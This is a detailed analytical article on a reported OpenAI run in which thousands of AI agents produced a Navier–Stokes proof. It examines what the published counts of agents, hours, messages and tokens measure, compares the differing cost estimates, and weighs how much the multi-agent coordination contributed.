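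A hierarchy is likely for a similar reason. The Navier–Stokes agents sent far more messages than one model could hold in its context, so no agent could follow the whole discussion. Large organisations of people deal with this by having some members summarise for others. 许 writes that agents can develop a division of labour, mutual review and layers of coordination by themselves, but this describes such systems in general. Brown did not say that the group of 10,000 had leaders, or how an agent found the right agent to ask.

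It is also unclear whether the agents had a shared memory, such as a folder or notes that every agent in the group could read. Brown mentioned only messages, and OpenAI's announcement gives only two examples of tools, the stored internet and the ability to run code. But some agent had to assemble the whole proof into one document, which would be awkward with messages alone. Shared files would also let agents that joined late catch up without asking others to repeat themselves. OpenAI may well have provided a shared memory without mentioning it.

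Brown's story of the two agents suggests that the group settled disagreements by comparing their reasoning until one agent found its mistake. This works well when a mistake is easy to see once someone points it out, as it often is in mathematics, but less well when both agents share a mistaken belief or when an agent trained to be cooperative gives way too easily. The agents could run code, so they might have tested some claims instead of arguing about them. OpenAI has not said how often they did, or what happened when a large part of the group disagreed with the rest.

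OpenAI could answer several of these questions by releasing its prompts. It must have a record of them, because it wrote that it had offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it used. The first prompts would show how specific the staff's suggestions were, and the follow-up prompts would show which ideas passed between groups and when.

OpenAI has said even less about the groups that failed. These include groups that worked on the other Millennium problems until staff moved them, those assigned A and B, and any others that tried C and D without success. The method was probably reliable if several groups were close to a proof on 5 September, but luck may have played a larger part if only one was close and the others had made no progress.

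The groups assigned A and B would be especially informative. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved in November that the fluid can blow up with no force, which means at least one of those two statements is false and some of OpenAI's agents were trying to prove it. Thousands of cooperative agents firmly instructed to prove a false statement might report that they are stuck, suspect that the statement is wrong, or convince each other of a faulty proof. OpenAI has not said which of these happened.

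## What the figures for agents, hours, messages and tokens measure

OpenAI's announcement gives several counts, and most of the numbers in the press go back to them.

| Published figure | What it counts | What it excludes or OpenAI has not stated |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 agents | Agents running at the same time in the group that found the proof | Agents in other groups |
| 88 hours | Clock time from the first launch to the proof | Training the model; 17 hours of formalization |
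| 2.7 million messages | Messages agents sent while working on Navier–Stokes | Their length and number of recipients |
| 130 billion output tokens | Text agents wrote while working on Navier–Stokes | Everything the agents read |
| 4.9 million messages, 300 billion output tokens | The same two counts for all the problems, including Navier–Stokes | How the rest divides among the other problems |
| Nearly 100 agents, about 50 hours | The work on the Euler proof | Its messages and tokens |

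### About 10,000 agents

OpenAI wrote that the group behind the proof "involved on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents". Strictly, "on the order of" means that 10,000 is the nearest power of ten, so the number could be anywhere from about 3,000 to about 30,000. OpenAI probably meant a number closer to 10,000, but it has not given an exact figure. TechSpot reported "as many as 10,000 AI agents", which changes the estimate into a maximum.

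All of these agents belonged to a single group. OpenAI has not said how many agents it ran in all the groups together.

"Concurrent" agents are those running at the same time. Replacing an agent that stops leaves the concurrent number unchanged but adds one to the total started. OpenAI did not say whether 10,000 was the group's largest or typical size. The largest is more likely, because staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems partway through the run.

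### 88 hours

The 88 hours began when OpenAI launched its first agents, whichever problem they were working on, and ended when the agents reached the proof on Saturday 5 September. This is elapsed time, and it doesn't include training the model, building the software that connected the agents, or the 17 hours GPT-6 Astra spent on the Lean version afterward. If GPT-6 Astra started as soon as the proof was ready, the time from first launch to checked proof was 105 hours, or a little over four days. That fits OpenAI's statement that it finished the Lean verification on 6 September.

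Some of the writing may also have been done outside the 88 hours. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him on 6 September that the proof was about 100 pages long, but the version it released two days later has about 165. OpenAI may have given him a loose estimate or expanded the exposition for publication. The 88 hours end at what OpenAI calls the agents' "resolution", which may not be the published proof.

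### Messages and output tokens

OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens "in the process of resolving the Navier–Stokes problem". It compared these figures with the totals for all the problems, so they probably cover every group that worked on Navier–Stokes, including those trying to prove that a fluid always stays smooth. But the phrase could refer to the successful group alone.

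OpenAI has not said whether a text sent to a hundred agents counts as one message or a hundred.

Besides messages, output tokens include code, notes, drafts and, very probably, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, since OpenAI charges for such reasoning as output in its public products. It is less clear whether the total includes the work Codex did when it consolidated the groups' findings. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that 130 billion output tokens equal roughly 100 billion words.

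Hardly any of that text is in the proof. If each of the 165 pages has about 1,200 tokens, which is a guess for a paper full of formulas, the proof has about 200,000 tokens, and the agents wrote roughly 650,000 tokens for every one in it. The rest would include failed attempts, repeated work, checking, and reasoning that led to the proof but was left out of it. OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

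Subtracting the Navier–Stokes counts from the totals leaves 2.2 million messages and 170 billion output tokens for all the other problems. That is about 77,000 tokens per message, compared with about 48,000 on Navier–Stokes. The Navier–Stokes agents therefore sent more messages for the amount they wrote, perhaps because more of them were working on the same problem.

### The missing input tokens

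OpenAI gave no figure for input tokens. This is easy to miss because people often leave out the word "output" when they cite the token count, as Patel did when he opened his interview with Brown by saying that the agents "spent 130 billion tokens".

Agents usually take in far more tokens than they produce. At each step, such as running a program or answering a message, the model receives the agent's context again as input. A system can cache the unchanged part so that it takes less computation to process, but developers still normally count it as input.

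*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) reports input and output tokens for 96 runs in which agents planned power systems. The agents read 276 million tokens and wrote 3.8 million, a ratio of 72 to 1. In the runs with several agents, the ratio was about 85 to 1 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 31 to 1 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. At those two ratios, the Navier–Stokes agents would have read between 4 and 11 trillion tokens.

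The real number could be much lower. The planning agents wrote only about 1,700 tokens per response, while an agent working on a hard proof might reason for tens of thousands of tokens before reading anything new. But even at five tokens read for each one written, the Navier–Stokes agents would have read 650 billion tokens, more than twice what OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems together. The amount of reading matters most for the cost of the run.

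### Averages per agent

Suppose that exactly 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes and that all of them ran for the full 88 hours. The published totals then give these averages:

- The agents worked for 880,000 agent-hours in total.
- Each agent wrote 13 million output tokens, or about 10 million words.
- Each agent wrote about 41 tokens per second.
- Each agent sent 270 messages, about one every 20 minutes.
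- The agents wrote about 48,000 output tokens for every message sent.

The last average is calculated from the two totals alone, so it doesn't depend on the number of agents. On average, an agent wrote the equivalent of a short book between messages. If the average message was 500 tokens long, messages made up about 1% of the output.

The average agent wrote 13 million tokens, which would have filled the model's context 13 times if the context held a million tokens, though that size is only a guess. Agents that ran for the whole period would therefore have had to condense or discard their earlier work repeatedly. Alternatively, OpenAI may have replaced agents as their contexts filled up, in which case many more than 10,000 took part and each wrote less.

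OpenAI doesn't say that all 10,000 agents ran throughout, though some accounts assume it. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年* (许), for example, describes about 10,000 agents running continuously for 88 hours. But OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler proof, when at most about 38 hours remained. The table shows how the averages change if the group did nearly all its work in a shorter period, or if "on the order of 10,000" meant a rather different number.

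| Agents | Hours at full size | Agent-hours | Output tokens per second, per agent | Time between an agent's messages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 88 | 880,000 | 41 | 20 minutes |
| 10,000 | 38 | 380,000 | 95 | 8 minutes |
| 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 | 181 | 4 minutes |
| 3,000 | 88 | 264,000 | 137 | 6 minutes |
| 30,000 | 88 | 2,640,000 | 14 | 59 minutes |

For simplicity, each row leaves out any work done before the group reached full size. If 1,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the first 50 hours, for example, the total in the second row would rise from 380,000 agent-hours to 430,000, and the speed would fall from 95 tokens per second to 84.

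The speed at which models write sets a rough limit on how late the group could have grown. A model writes one token at a time, and large models commonly produce 50 to 150 per second, although some specialised hardware runs them much faster. Agents also stop writing while they wait for a program to finish, which lowers their average. An average of 41 or even 95 tokens per second is therefore plausible, but 181 would require unusually fast hardware or far more than 10,000 agents.

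The totals closely fit a late shift to Navier–Stokes. If the agents had spent the first 50 hours entirely on other problems and the last 38 entirely on Navier–Stokes, they would have written 170 billion tokens in the first period and 130 billion in the second, or about 944,000 tokens per second before the switch and 950,000 after it. Such similar rates are what one would expect if OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing power for the effort and moved nearly all of it to Navier–Stokes once the Euler proof was done.

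The match is partly luck, because some groups worked on Navier–Stokes from the start and others may have continued with different problems after the switch. Still, it makes the second row of the table more believable than the first. Under the same simplification, the message rate rises from about 12 per second to about 20 after the switch, although each agent writes no faster.

The Euler work barely affects these figures. Nearly 100 agents ran for about 50 hours, or at most 5,000 agent-hours. At 95 tokens per second, they would have written about 1.7 billion tokens, around 1% of the total for either Navier–Stokes or the other problems.

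### The conversion to 4,000 years of human thought

In the interview with Brown, Patel said that 130 billion tokens would be "a human thinking for 4,000 years", working eight hours a day and a normal working week. He didn't say how fast he assumed a person thinks, but the rate follows from his numbers. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so 4,000 years are 8 million hours, and

$$\frac{130\times 10^{9}\ \text{tokens}}{8\times 10^{6}\ \text{hours}} \approx 16{,}000\ \text{tokens per hour} \approx 200\ \text{words per minute}.$$

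Patel's imaginary person therefore thinks in words, a little faster than most people talk, for the whole of every working day. That rate is reasonable for an inner monologue, but the number of years depends on it. At 40 words per minute, closer to ordinary typing speed, the same text would take about 20,000 years.

If an hour of an agent's work equals an hour of a person's, the system's 880,000 agent-hours come to 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Patel's figure of 4,000 years is about nine times larger because the average agent wrote 41 tokens per second, while the person in his comparison thinks at about 4.5. If the group reached full size only for the last 38 hours, the estimate based on hours falls to 190 years. Patel's would not change, since it depends only on the number of tokens.

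A single agent that never stopped to sleep would need about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens at 41 tokens per second.

Each of these conversions is arithmetically correct, and Patel's vividly conveys the amount of text, but it is a poor guide to how long a mathematician would have needed for the proof. People don't put every thought into words, and much of what the agents wrote may have duplicated other agents' work. The history of human work on the problem suggests far shorter times. Quanta Magazine traces the forced approach to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, and within two years he and Córdoba had proved blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with an irregular force. They had not solved the prize problem, but had developed an important part of the approach in a few years.

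The agents did not make research hundreds of thousands of times faster, although 4,000 years is about 400,000 times as long as 88 hours. 许 warns against that reading, citing duplicated work, communication overhead and the difficulty of coordinating so many agents. The ratio also compares one person with thousands of agents. If 10,000 people divided the same amount of thinking among themselves, they would finish far sooner than one person, even if none of them thought any faster.

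### Discrepancies in the press

Directly after describing the Navier–Stokes proof, Quanta Magazine reported that "in total, the agents sent almost 5 million messages", but that total covers all the problems. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, so using the larger figure for that proof overestimates their communication by about 80%. Dividing the 130 billion Navier–Stokes tokens by the larger figure also gives about 27,000 tokens per message instead of 48,000.

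OpenAI says it used nearly 100 agents for the Euler proof, a statement Quanta quotes word for word. A figure of 1,000, attributed to Nature, has also circulated, but OpenAI's is the better one to use because OpenAI ran the agents. Even with 1,000 agents, the Euler work would have taken only 50,000 agent-hours, a small part of the whole effort.

Semafor's launch date of 28 August is an error. Scientific American reported that Bubeck said at the press briefing that OpenAI developed the proof "over the weekend". That is true of the end of the project, since the agents finished on a Saturday and GPT-6 Astra completed the Lean version on the Sunday. But at least 64 of the 88 hours fell on weekdays, even if the proof arrived just before midnight on Saturday. Bubeck may have meant the final stage or been speaking loosely. OpenAI's written account gives specific dates and is the safer source for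 when the work took place.

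## What the run cost and why the estimates differ

OpenAI has not published a dollar figure for the Navier–Stokes run. Its staff have spoken of millions of dollars, and outside estimates range from about $1 million to more than $40 million. The estimates differ partly because only OpenAI knows some of the facts, but a good deal of the disagreement arises because people use "cost" to mean different things.

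### Four meanings of cost

- The marginal computing cost is the extra money OpenAI spent on computing because the run took place.
- The customer price is what an outsider would have paid OpenAI for the same work at its list prices.
- The cost of the whole effort adds the agents' work on all the other problems, including those they failed to solve.
- The full cost also includes training the model.

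The cost of the whole effort can mean either what OpenAI spent or what a customer would pay for it. A useful estimate therefore has to specify which work it covers and which of these two costs it uses, and most published estimates leave out at least one of these details.

The price OpenAI charges customers can differ widely from what OpenAI itself spends. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a bill of $1,305,088.81 that Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, incurred in 30 days by running about 100 copies of Codex on his own open-source project. A customer would have owed the full $1.3 million, but OpenAI covered the bill, so its expense was the cost of running the chips.

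Marginal cost is hard to estimate even for OpenAI, because the company pays for its chips whether or not it uses them. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the run added little cost beyond electricity. If the run displaced paying customers or another experiment, its cost also includes the value of what OpenAI gave up. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold in August, which may have left some chips free, but the company hasn't said where the agents' computing power came from. A practical compromise is to price each hour of chip time at the market rental rate.

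### What OpenAI's staff said

OpenAI's executives said on the press call that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", Axios reported. Bubeck estimated the computational cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Brown called the run a "very expensive process", Metz reported, and added that the cost of running AI tends to fall as companies improve their efficiency.

The three statements agree, but they all came from one company at about the same time, so they aren't independent confirmations. It is also unclear which costs they include. "Computational cost" sounds like OpenAI's own spending, though Bubeck could have valued the tokens at list price, as in Steinberger's bill. "The cost of solving the problem" sounds like it covers only Navier–Stokes and not the agents' work on other problems.

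Electricity was probably a small part of the run's multimillion-dollar cost, although Metz attributes the cost to it. A leading chip and its cooling draw very roughly 2 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 20 cents an hour, while renting the chip costs several dollars an hour. Most of the expense is the chip itself and the building that houses it.

### The outside estimates

On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison calculated on his blog that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. He noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew what the internal model cost to run. The 300 billion tokens cover every problem the agents attempted, so his figure is for the whole effort, not the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

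AINews, a newsletter from Latent Space, put "130B tokens (>$40M)" in its headline about the result. The 130 billion tokens cover Navier–Stokes alone. The headline gives no method for the dollar figure and doesn't specify whether it is OpenAI's cost or a customer's.

A figure of roughly $22 million, attributed to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, has also circulated. OpenAI charges $75 per million output tokens for very long prompts, so 300 billion output tokens would cost $22.5 million, which is close to that figure. The match could be a coincidence, since other combinations of tokens and prices give similar totals.

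The engineer Karthik Duraisamy estimated the price for a customer at several million to about ten million dollars, depending on how much the agents read and how much of it was cached. He guessed that OpenAI's own computing cost was near $1 million. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who report these figures, describe this as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. They cite it directly after the 130 billion tokens, so it very probably covers Navier–Stokes alone.

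Dividing each estimate by the number of output tokens makes them easier to compare.

| Estimate | Work it covers | Whose cost | Dollars per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Willison: $15 million | All problems | A customer's | 50 |
| AINews: more than $40 million | Navier–Stokes | Not stated | More than 308 |
| Mowshowitz: about $22 million | Unclear | Unclear | 73 for all problems, 169 for Navier–Stokes alone |
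| Duraisamy: up to about $10 million | Navier–Stokes, very probably | A customer's | Up to about 77 |
| Duraisamy: about $1 million | Navier–Stokes, very probably | OpenAI's | About 8 |

AINews's total is more than twice Willison's, even though AINews assumed fewer than half as many tokens. Its cost per token is therefore about six times his.

### The formula and a worked example

A customer's bill for a run like this has three main parts:

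$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cost} ={}& \text{output tokens}\times\text{output price}\\
&+\text{uncached input tokens}\times\text{input price}\\
&+\text{cached input tokens}\times\text{cached-input price}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The internal model has no list price, so estimates usually use GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra, $10 per million uncached input tokens and $1 per million cached ones. Input that the system stores for later reuse costs $12.50 per million tokens, but the examples here ignore that higher rate.

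At $50 per million tokens, the 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes work come to $6.5 million. Willison's $15 million estimate applies the same price to 300 billion tokens.

Suppose now that the agents read five tokens for each one they wrote, and that 90% of what they read was cached. They would have read 650 billion tokens, 65 billion of them uncached and 585 billion cached. With tokens counted in millions, the bill is

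$$
130{,}000\times 50 + 65{,}000\times 10 + 585{,}000\times 1 = 7{,}735{,}000\ \text{dollars}.
$$

At that ratio, reading adds only about a fifth to the price of the output. But agents may read far more, since the ratios in the power-system planning runs were 31 and 85 to one. The table shows the cost of the Navier–Stokes run, in millions of dollars, at several ratios.

| Tokens read per token written | No caching | 90% cached | 99% cached |
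|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 31 | 46.8 | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| 85 | 117.0 | 27.5 | 18.5 |

The column without caching is unrealistic for agents that work for days, because most of an agent's context stays the same from one step to the next. The Next Web reports that Steinberger's bill covered 603 billion tokens, with GPT-5.5 doing at least part of the work, so the average price was $2.16 per million. That is less than the $4 per million that OpenAI now lists for uncached input to the later GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the tokens were very probably cached input. Pricing all the tokens as output, at the $20 per million listed for GPT-5.6 Sol, would give $12 million, about nine times the real bill.

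The $6.5 million figure, by contrast, includes the cost of the text the agents wrote but not the text they read, so it is best treated as a minimum for a customer paying Astra's standard price.

The output price also varies. OpenAI charges more for long prompts and for its faster service, and half price for Batch and Flex, two services for work that can wait.

| GPT-6 Astra service | Output price per million tokens | Navier–Stokes output | Output on all problems |
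|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Batch or Flex | $25 | $3.3 million | $7.5 million |
| Standard | $50 | $6.5 million | $15 million |
| Standard, long prompts | $75 | $9.8 million | $22.5 million |
| Fast mode | $100 | $13 million | $30 million |
| Fast mode, long prompts | $150 | $19.5 million | $45 million |

The choice of service alone can change the estimate sixfold. The half-price rate is hard to justify for this run because agents waiting for each other's messages need prompt replies. The long-prompt rate, which applies to any request with more than 272,000 input tokens and also doubles the price of input, is more plausible. Agents that each wrote millions of tokens could easily have reached that context size unless they condensed their notes often.

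A customer would also have had trouble buying the run. The highest usage tier on OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra allows 40 million tokens a minute. If the agents wrote nearly all of the Navier–Stokes text in the last 38 hours, they produced about 57 million output tokens a minute, not counting anything they read. The customer price is therefore hypothetical, because the internal model wasn't for sale and the public model's limit was too low. A large customer could presumably have negotiated a higher limit, and perhaps a discount.

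Steinberger's bill allows a rough check on the cost without guessing how much the agents read. If his 100 copies of Codex ran nonstop for 30 days, they worked 72,000 agent-hours at about $18 an hour. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes agents' 380,000 to 880,000 hours would cost between $7 million and $16 million. This range agrees with the middle of the token estimates, but partly by luck, because his agents were writing software with an older model and may have been idle some of the time. Even so, the check makes a bill of $100 million very hard to believe.

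### Where the factor of forty comes from

The estimates range from about $1 million to more than $40 million. Output at Astra's standard price comes to $6.5 million, about 6.5 times the lowest estimate and about a sixth of the highest.

The lower gap exists because OpenAI charges customers more than it pays for computing. Its list prices also have to help pay for training, research, staff and chips that sit idle at quiet hours, and they may include a profit. If Duraisamy's $1 million estimate is right, the computing costs OpenAI about 15 cents for each dollar of output at list price, and less if the customer's bill also includes charges for the text the agents read.

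The upper gap is harder to explain, because AINews gave only the total. There are at least three ways to get from $6.5 million to $40 million:

- The internal model might cost a customer about six times as much as GPT-6 Astra. This isn't absurd, as Astra already costs five times as much as GPT-6 Sol, the next model down in OpenAI's price list. Another step of that size would mean $250 per million output tokens, or $32.5 million for Navier–Stokes.
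- The estimate might include a great deal of reading. At Astra's prices, 31 tokens read for each one written would bring the bill to $47 million with no caching at all. With 90% of the reading cached, the ratio would have to be about 136 to one.
- The headline might combine a price for all 300 billion tokens with the smaller token count. At the price for long prompts in Fast mode, 300 billion tokens cost $45 million.

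OpenAI has not priced the model, so the higher price is a guess, though a reasonable one. The reading would have to be either implausibly wasteful or far heavier than in the planning runs. The mismatch of totals would be an error. None of these explanations makes "more than $40 million" a good estimate of what the proof cost. Without a method, that figure deserves less weight than Willison's or Duraisamy's, whose assumptions readers can change.

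Willison's and Duraisamy's estimates hardly conflict. Willison's $15 million falls to $6.5 million with the Navier–Stokes token count, which is within Duraisamy's range for what a customer would pay. The top of that range, $10 million, leaves another $3.5 million for reading tokens, enough to read about 14 tokens for each one written if 90% of those read were cached.

### OpenAI's own computing cost

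Outsiders can estimate OpenAI's spending from its revenue or from the chips it used. The research group Epoch AI used the first method for August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was the flagship model. It estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to run its models. If the same ratio held for the Navier–Stokes run, output worth $6.5 million at list price would have cost OpenAI about $4.3 million.

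That proportion is probably too high to use here, because Epoch AI's figures cover all of OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, which a very large number of people use without paying. Customers who pay by the token presumably bring in more for each dollar of computing. How much more is not public, and the proportion may have changed since 2025.

The chip-hour calculation requires a rental price and a speed, and OpenAI has disclosed neither for this model. It is therefore better to start from the dollar estimates and work out what they imply, assuming that a leading chip rents for $4 an hour and that the agents did nearly all their Navier–Stokes work in 38 hours.

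| OpenAI's computing cost | Chip-hours | Chips running for 38 hours | Chips per agent | Output tokens per second, per chip |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 million | 250,000 | 6,600 | 0.7 | 144 |
| $5 million | 1,250,000 | 33,000 | 3.3 | 29 |
| $40 million | 10,000,000 | 263,000 | 26 | 4 |

The last column averages over the time a chip spends reading as well as writing. A chip that handles many requests at once can often write hundreds of tokens a second with a large model, so an average of 144 is quite possible. Very long contexts would slow it down, as would a model so big that it has to be spread over many chips, and 29 would then be believable too. But using 26 chips per agent, with each chip averaging four tokens a second, would be remarkably inefficient. The $40 million figure is therefore very unlikely to be OpenAI's own computing cost, even if it is a fair guess at a customer's price.

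The number of chips needed doesn't rule out a cost of $5 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI could have supplied 33,000 chips for a day and a half in September 2026.

All of this is consistent with the work on Navier–Stokes having cost OpenAI $1–5 million. Including the other problems in proportion to their output would raise the total to about $2–12 million.

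### Which estimates can be true together

Willison's $15 million estimate is compatible with Duraisamy's $10 million or less because Willison priced the whole effort, not just Navier–Stokes. Duraisamy's two figures are also compatible, because one is the price a customer would pay and the other is OpenAI's own expense. Mowshowitz's $22 million would fit with both estimates if it covers all the problems at the long-prompt price. If it covers Navier–Stokes alone, it is more than twice Duraisamy's upper limit, which would mean that the agents read a great deal of text or used a model that costs more than Astra.

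If Bubeck's "several million" means OpenAI's own spending on Navier–Stokes, Duraisamy's guess of $1 million is several times too low. Both could be right if Bubeck used list prices, since the output alone comes to $6.5 million at those prices. Counting the other problems explains less of the difference, because it raises Duraisamy's $1 million only to about $2.3 million. Bubeck is the more reliable source because he works at OpenAI and could have seen the real amount, but it isn't clear which amount he was describing.

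AINews's figure conflicts with Duraisamy's range for what a customer would pay, if both used Astra's prices. It also seems inconsistent with the executives' "millions of dollars", since few people would describe more than $40 million that way. The figure could still be correct if it refers to the price of a future product that costs six times as much as Astra.

The most defensible estimate of what the Navier–Stokes work would cost a customer at Astra's prices is roughly $7 million to $15 million. This range assumes between roughly 0 and 31 cached input tokens per output token, and it would be higher if many prompts were very long. OpenAI could remove most of the remaining uncertainty by publishing the number of input tokens and the share that was cached.

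### Training, formalization and staff

All of these estimates leave out the cost of training the model. Training a model costs far more than asking it a question, so the total depends on how much of the training cost is included.

Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 cluster had between 40,000 and 100,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per hour for each of those older chips, a cluster of that size would cost about $2 million to $5 million a day, or $15 million to $38 million for the eight days from the start of the internal model's training to the proof. On most estimates, that is more than the run itself cost. OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips it used, and these figures exclude the cost of training the earlier model that the internal model started from.

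Charging the full training cost to one theorem would be misleading, because OpenAI would have trained the model anyway and the same model went on to resolve more than 100 other problems. A fair share for Navier–Stokes might be small, but there's no agreed way to divide the cost. Adding the training cost to a customer's price would also count some of it twice, since customers already help pay for training through the list price.

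The Lean version accounts for much less of the cost. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) puts it at 616,000 lines, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives 230,000. Assuming 15 tokens a line, which is a guess, the longer count is about 9.2 million tokens, or about $460 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. Astra surely wrote far more than it kept, but even a thousand tokens written for each one in the final version would cost only about $460,000, although the tokens it read would add to that. The estimates also leave out the salaries of the people who steered the agents, but a few days' pay is unlikely to change the total much.

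### The August proofs and the cost of failures

Five weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that each of the ten proofs cost under $2,000. At list price, the output tokens alone for the Navier–Stokes proof cost more than 3,000 times as much.

The $2,000 budget for an August proof would buy 40 million output tokens at GPT-6 Astra's price. An average agent in the Navier–Stokes group wrote about 13 million tokens, so that budget would have covered the output of about three of the 10,000 agents. Other important results have needed similarly little output. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how Anthropic's model Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%. Claude used about sixty subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics.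 At Astra's price, that output would cost about $1,550, though Anthropic's prices differ and the count may leave out other text.

The August figure and the Navier–Stokes estimates don't measure quite the same thing. A company that reports the cost of a proof usually counts the work that led to that proof and leaves out attempts that produced nothing. But a mathematician planning a budget needs to include the cost of failed attempts, because nobody can tell in advance which attempts will succeed.

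OpenAI's October release suggests a success rate of very roughly 9%, or about ten failures for each success. If every attempt cost $2,000, each proof would cost about $22,000 with failures included. Failures may well cost more than successes, because an agent stops when it has a proof but can spend its whole budget on a problem it can't solve. If each failure cost twice as much as a success, the total would be about $42,000 per proof. These numbers are only illustrative, since the October problems were a different set and OpenAI's success rate on the August ones may have been higher or lower.

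The Navier–Stokes announcement is more complete than most because it includes the token count for all the problems as well as the count for the proof. The agents' 170 billion tokens on other problems would cost $8.5 million at Astra's output price. The successful Euler work probably accounts for less than $100,000 of that. So for each dollar of output on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI spent another $1.30 on the other problems, nearly all of it on work that led to no result announced that day.

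Even the Navier–Stokes count probably includes the work of groups that failed, but it would not include any earlier attempts OpenAI made on the problem with weaker models. A team attempting another famous problem therefore could not assume that $6.5 million, or even $15 million, would be enough. OpenAI spent part of that money on five other Millennium problems and announced no solution to any of them.

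## How much the large number of agents contributed

The model might have found the proof with 1,000 agents, or with 100 and more time. OpenAI has published no run on Navier–Stokes with a smaller group, so the evidence has to come from statements by its staff, smaller runs on other problems, and experiments that compare groups of agents with single agents.

### Model, computation and coordination

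The run could owe its success to the model, to the amount of computation, or to the way the agents worked together.

If the system succeeded because its model was better at mathematics than earlier models, a much smaller group of agents would have found the proof too.

If the amount of computation was decisive, the agents succeeded because they wrote 130 billion tokens between them, and it mattered little how OpenAI divided the writing. One agent could have done it over many years, or thousands could have done it in days without exchanging a message.

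The benefit of coordination is whatever the agents gained from working together, beyond the extra computation. They could divide the work, check each other's arguments and share partial results.

Large numbers help even without coordination, because every agent is another chance. If one agent succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent agents succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

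An agent with one chance in 10,000 will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 such agents have a 63% chance between them.

Exchanging partial results can help far more. Suppose that a proof has five hard steps, that each agent has a one-in-ten chance of finding any given step, and that agents recognise a correct step when they see one. An agent working alone has a one-in-100,000 chance of finding all five, so 10,000 agents that share nothing have only about a 10% chance of producing a complete proof. If agents share every step they find, 100 of them have a more than 99.9% chance.

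These numbers are invented, and they overstate the benefit of coordination, because a step that is hard for one agent tends to be hard for all of them, and a group can accept a wrong step. But they show that coordination and a large number of agents can substitute for each other. If the Navier–Stokes agents coordinated well, the proof may have needed far fewer than 10,000 of them.

### Brown's view that the agents deserve little of the credit

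In his interview with Patel on 17 September, Noam Brown said he would not give the multi-agent system even 10% of the credit for the solution. The Chinese translations by 程, 许 and 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*, all use this wording in the interview itself. 程 and 许 wrote "at most 10%" in the summaries they added, which sounds like a calculated upper limit, whereas "not even 10%" is closer to an emphatic way of saying "very little". Brown described no calculation behind the figure.

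His main reason was that OpenAI had trained a very strong general model that could work for a long time and think in parallel. He added that people tend to give multi-agent systems too much credit because they are new and eye-catching.

Brown works on multi-agent systems, so he had no obvious reason to play them down. His employer, OpenAI, sells access to its models, but it also sells multi-agent tools. 林 reports that it opened multi-agent controls to outside developers on 29 September, less than two weeks after the interview. Brown was giving an opinion, but for these reasons it is worth taking seriously.

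He also described what a group loses by working in parallel. Its context is divided, and its speed increases slightly less than in proportion to the number of agents. 许's summary adds duplicated work and communication overhead. Those are reasonable additions, but Brown answered Patel's question about the losses with measurements of speed.

The measurements came from GPT-5.6, which Brown called OpenAI's first model with a real multi-agent system. OpenAI had tested it on benchmarks with one, four and sixteen agents. On some benchmarks, four agents finished twice as fast as one but cost twice as much, since all four worked for half the time. Sixteen agents were faster still, but a little less efficient.

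### Testing the argument

Brown didn't set out a formal argument, but his remarks amount to this:

1. The model is strong enough to find a proof of this kind.
2. A model does better the longer it thinks.
3. A group of agents is a way to do that thinking in parallel, so it saves time but adds little that one agent could not eventually do.
4. The model therefore made the proof possible, and the group mainly made it quick.

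The first premise has good support. Nearly every manuscript that OpenAI released in October came from one prompt to one agent, so the model can solve hard research problems without a group of agents. However, none of these manuscripts settled a Millennium problem, and a group may be necessary for problems that difficult.

Brown's own forecast gives a reason for doubt. According to 许, Brown measured progress by how long a human mathematician would need for the hardest tasks that models could do. That time had risen roughly tenfold each year, from about 5 seconds for school word problems to about 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On that trend, he expected a Millennium problem to be solved around 2028. The proof came about two years early, when the trend implied that models could only do tasks about a hundred times shorter. Either the model was well ahead of the trend,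 or the huge amount of parallel work made up some of the difference. The October manuscripts suggest that the model was well ahead, but they can't show that this accounts for the whole difference.

The second premise is well established on benchmarks, though it makes the 10% figure harder to interpret. In an earlier interview on the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, Brown said that a model's capability now depends on how much its user spends running it. He said that $10,000 achieves much more than $10, and $10 million more still, but that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, could do little even with $10 million.

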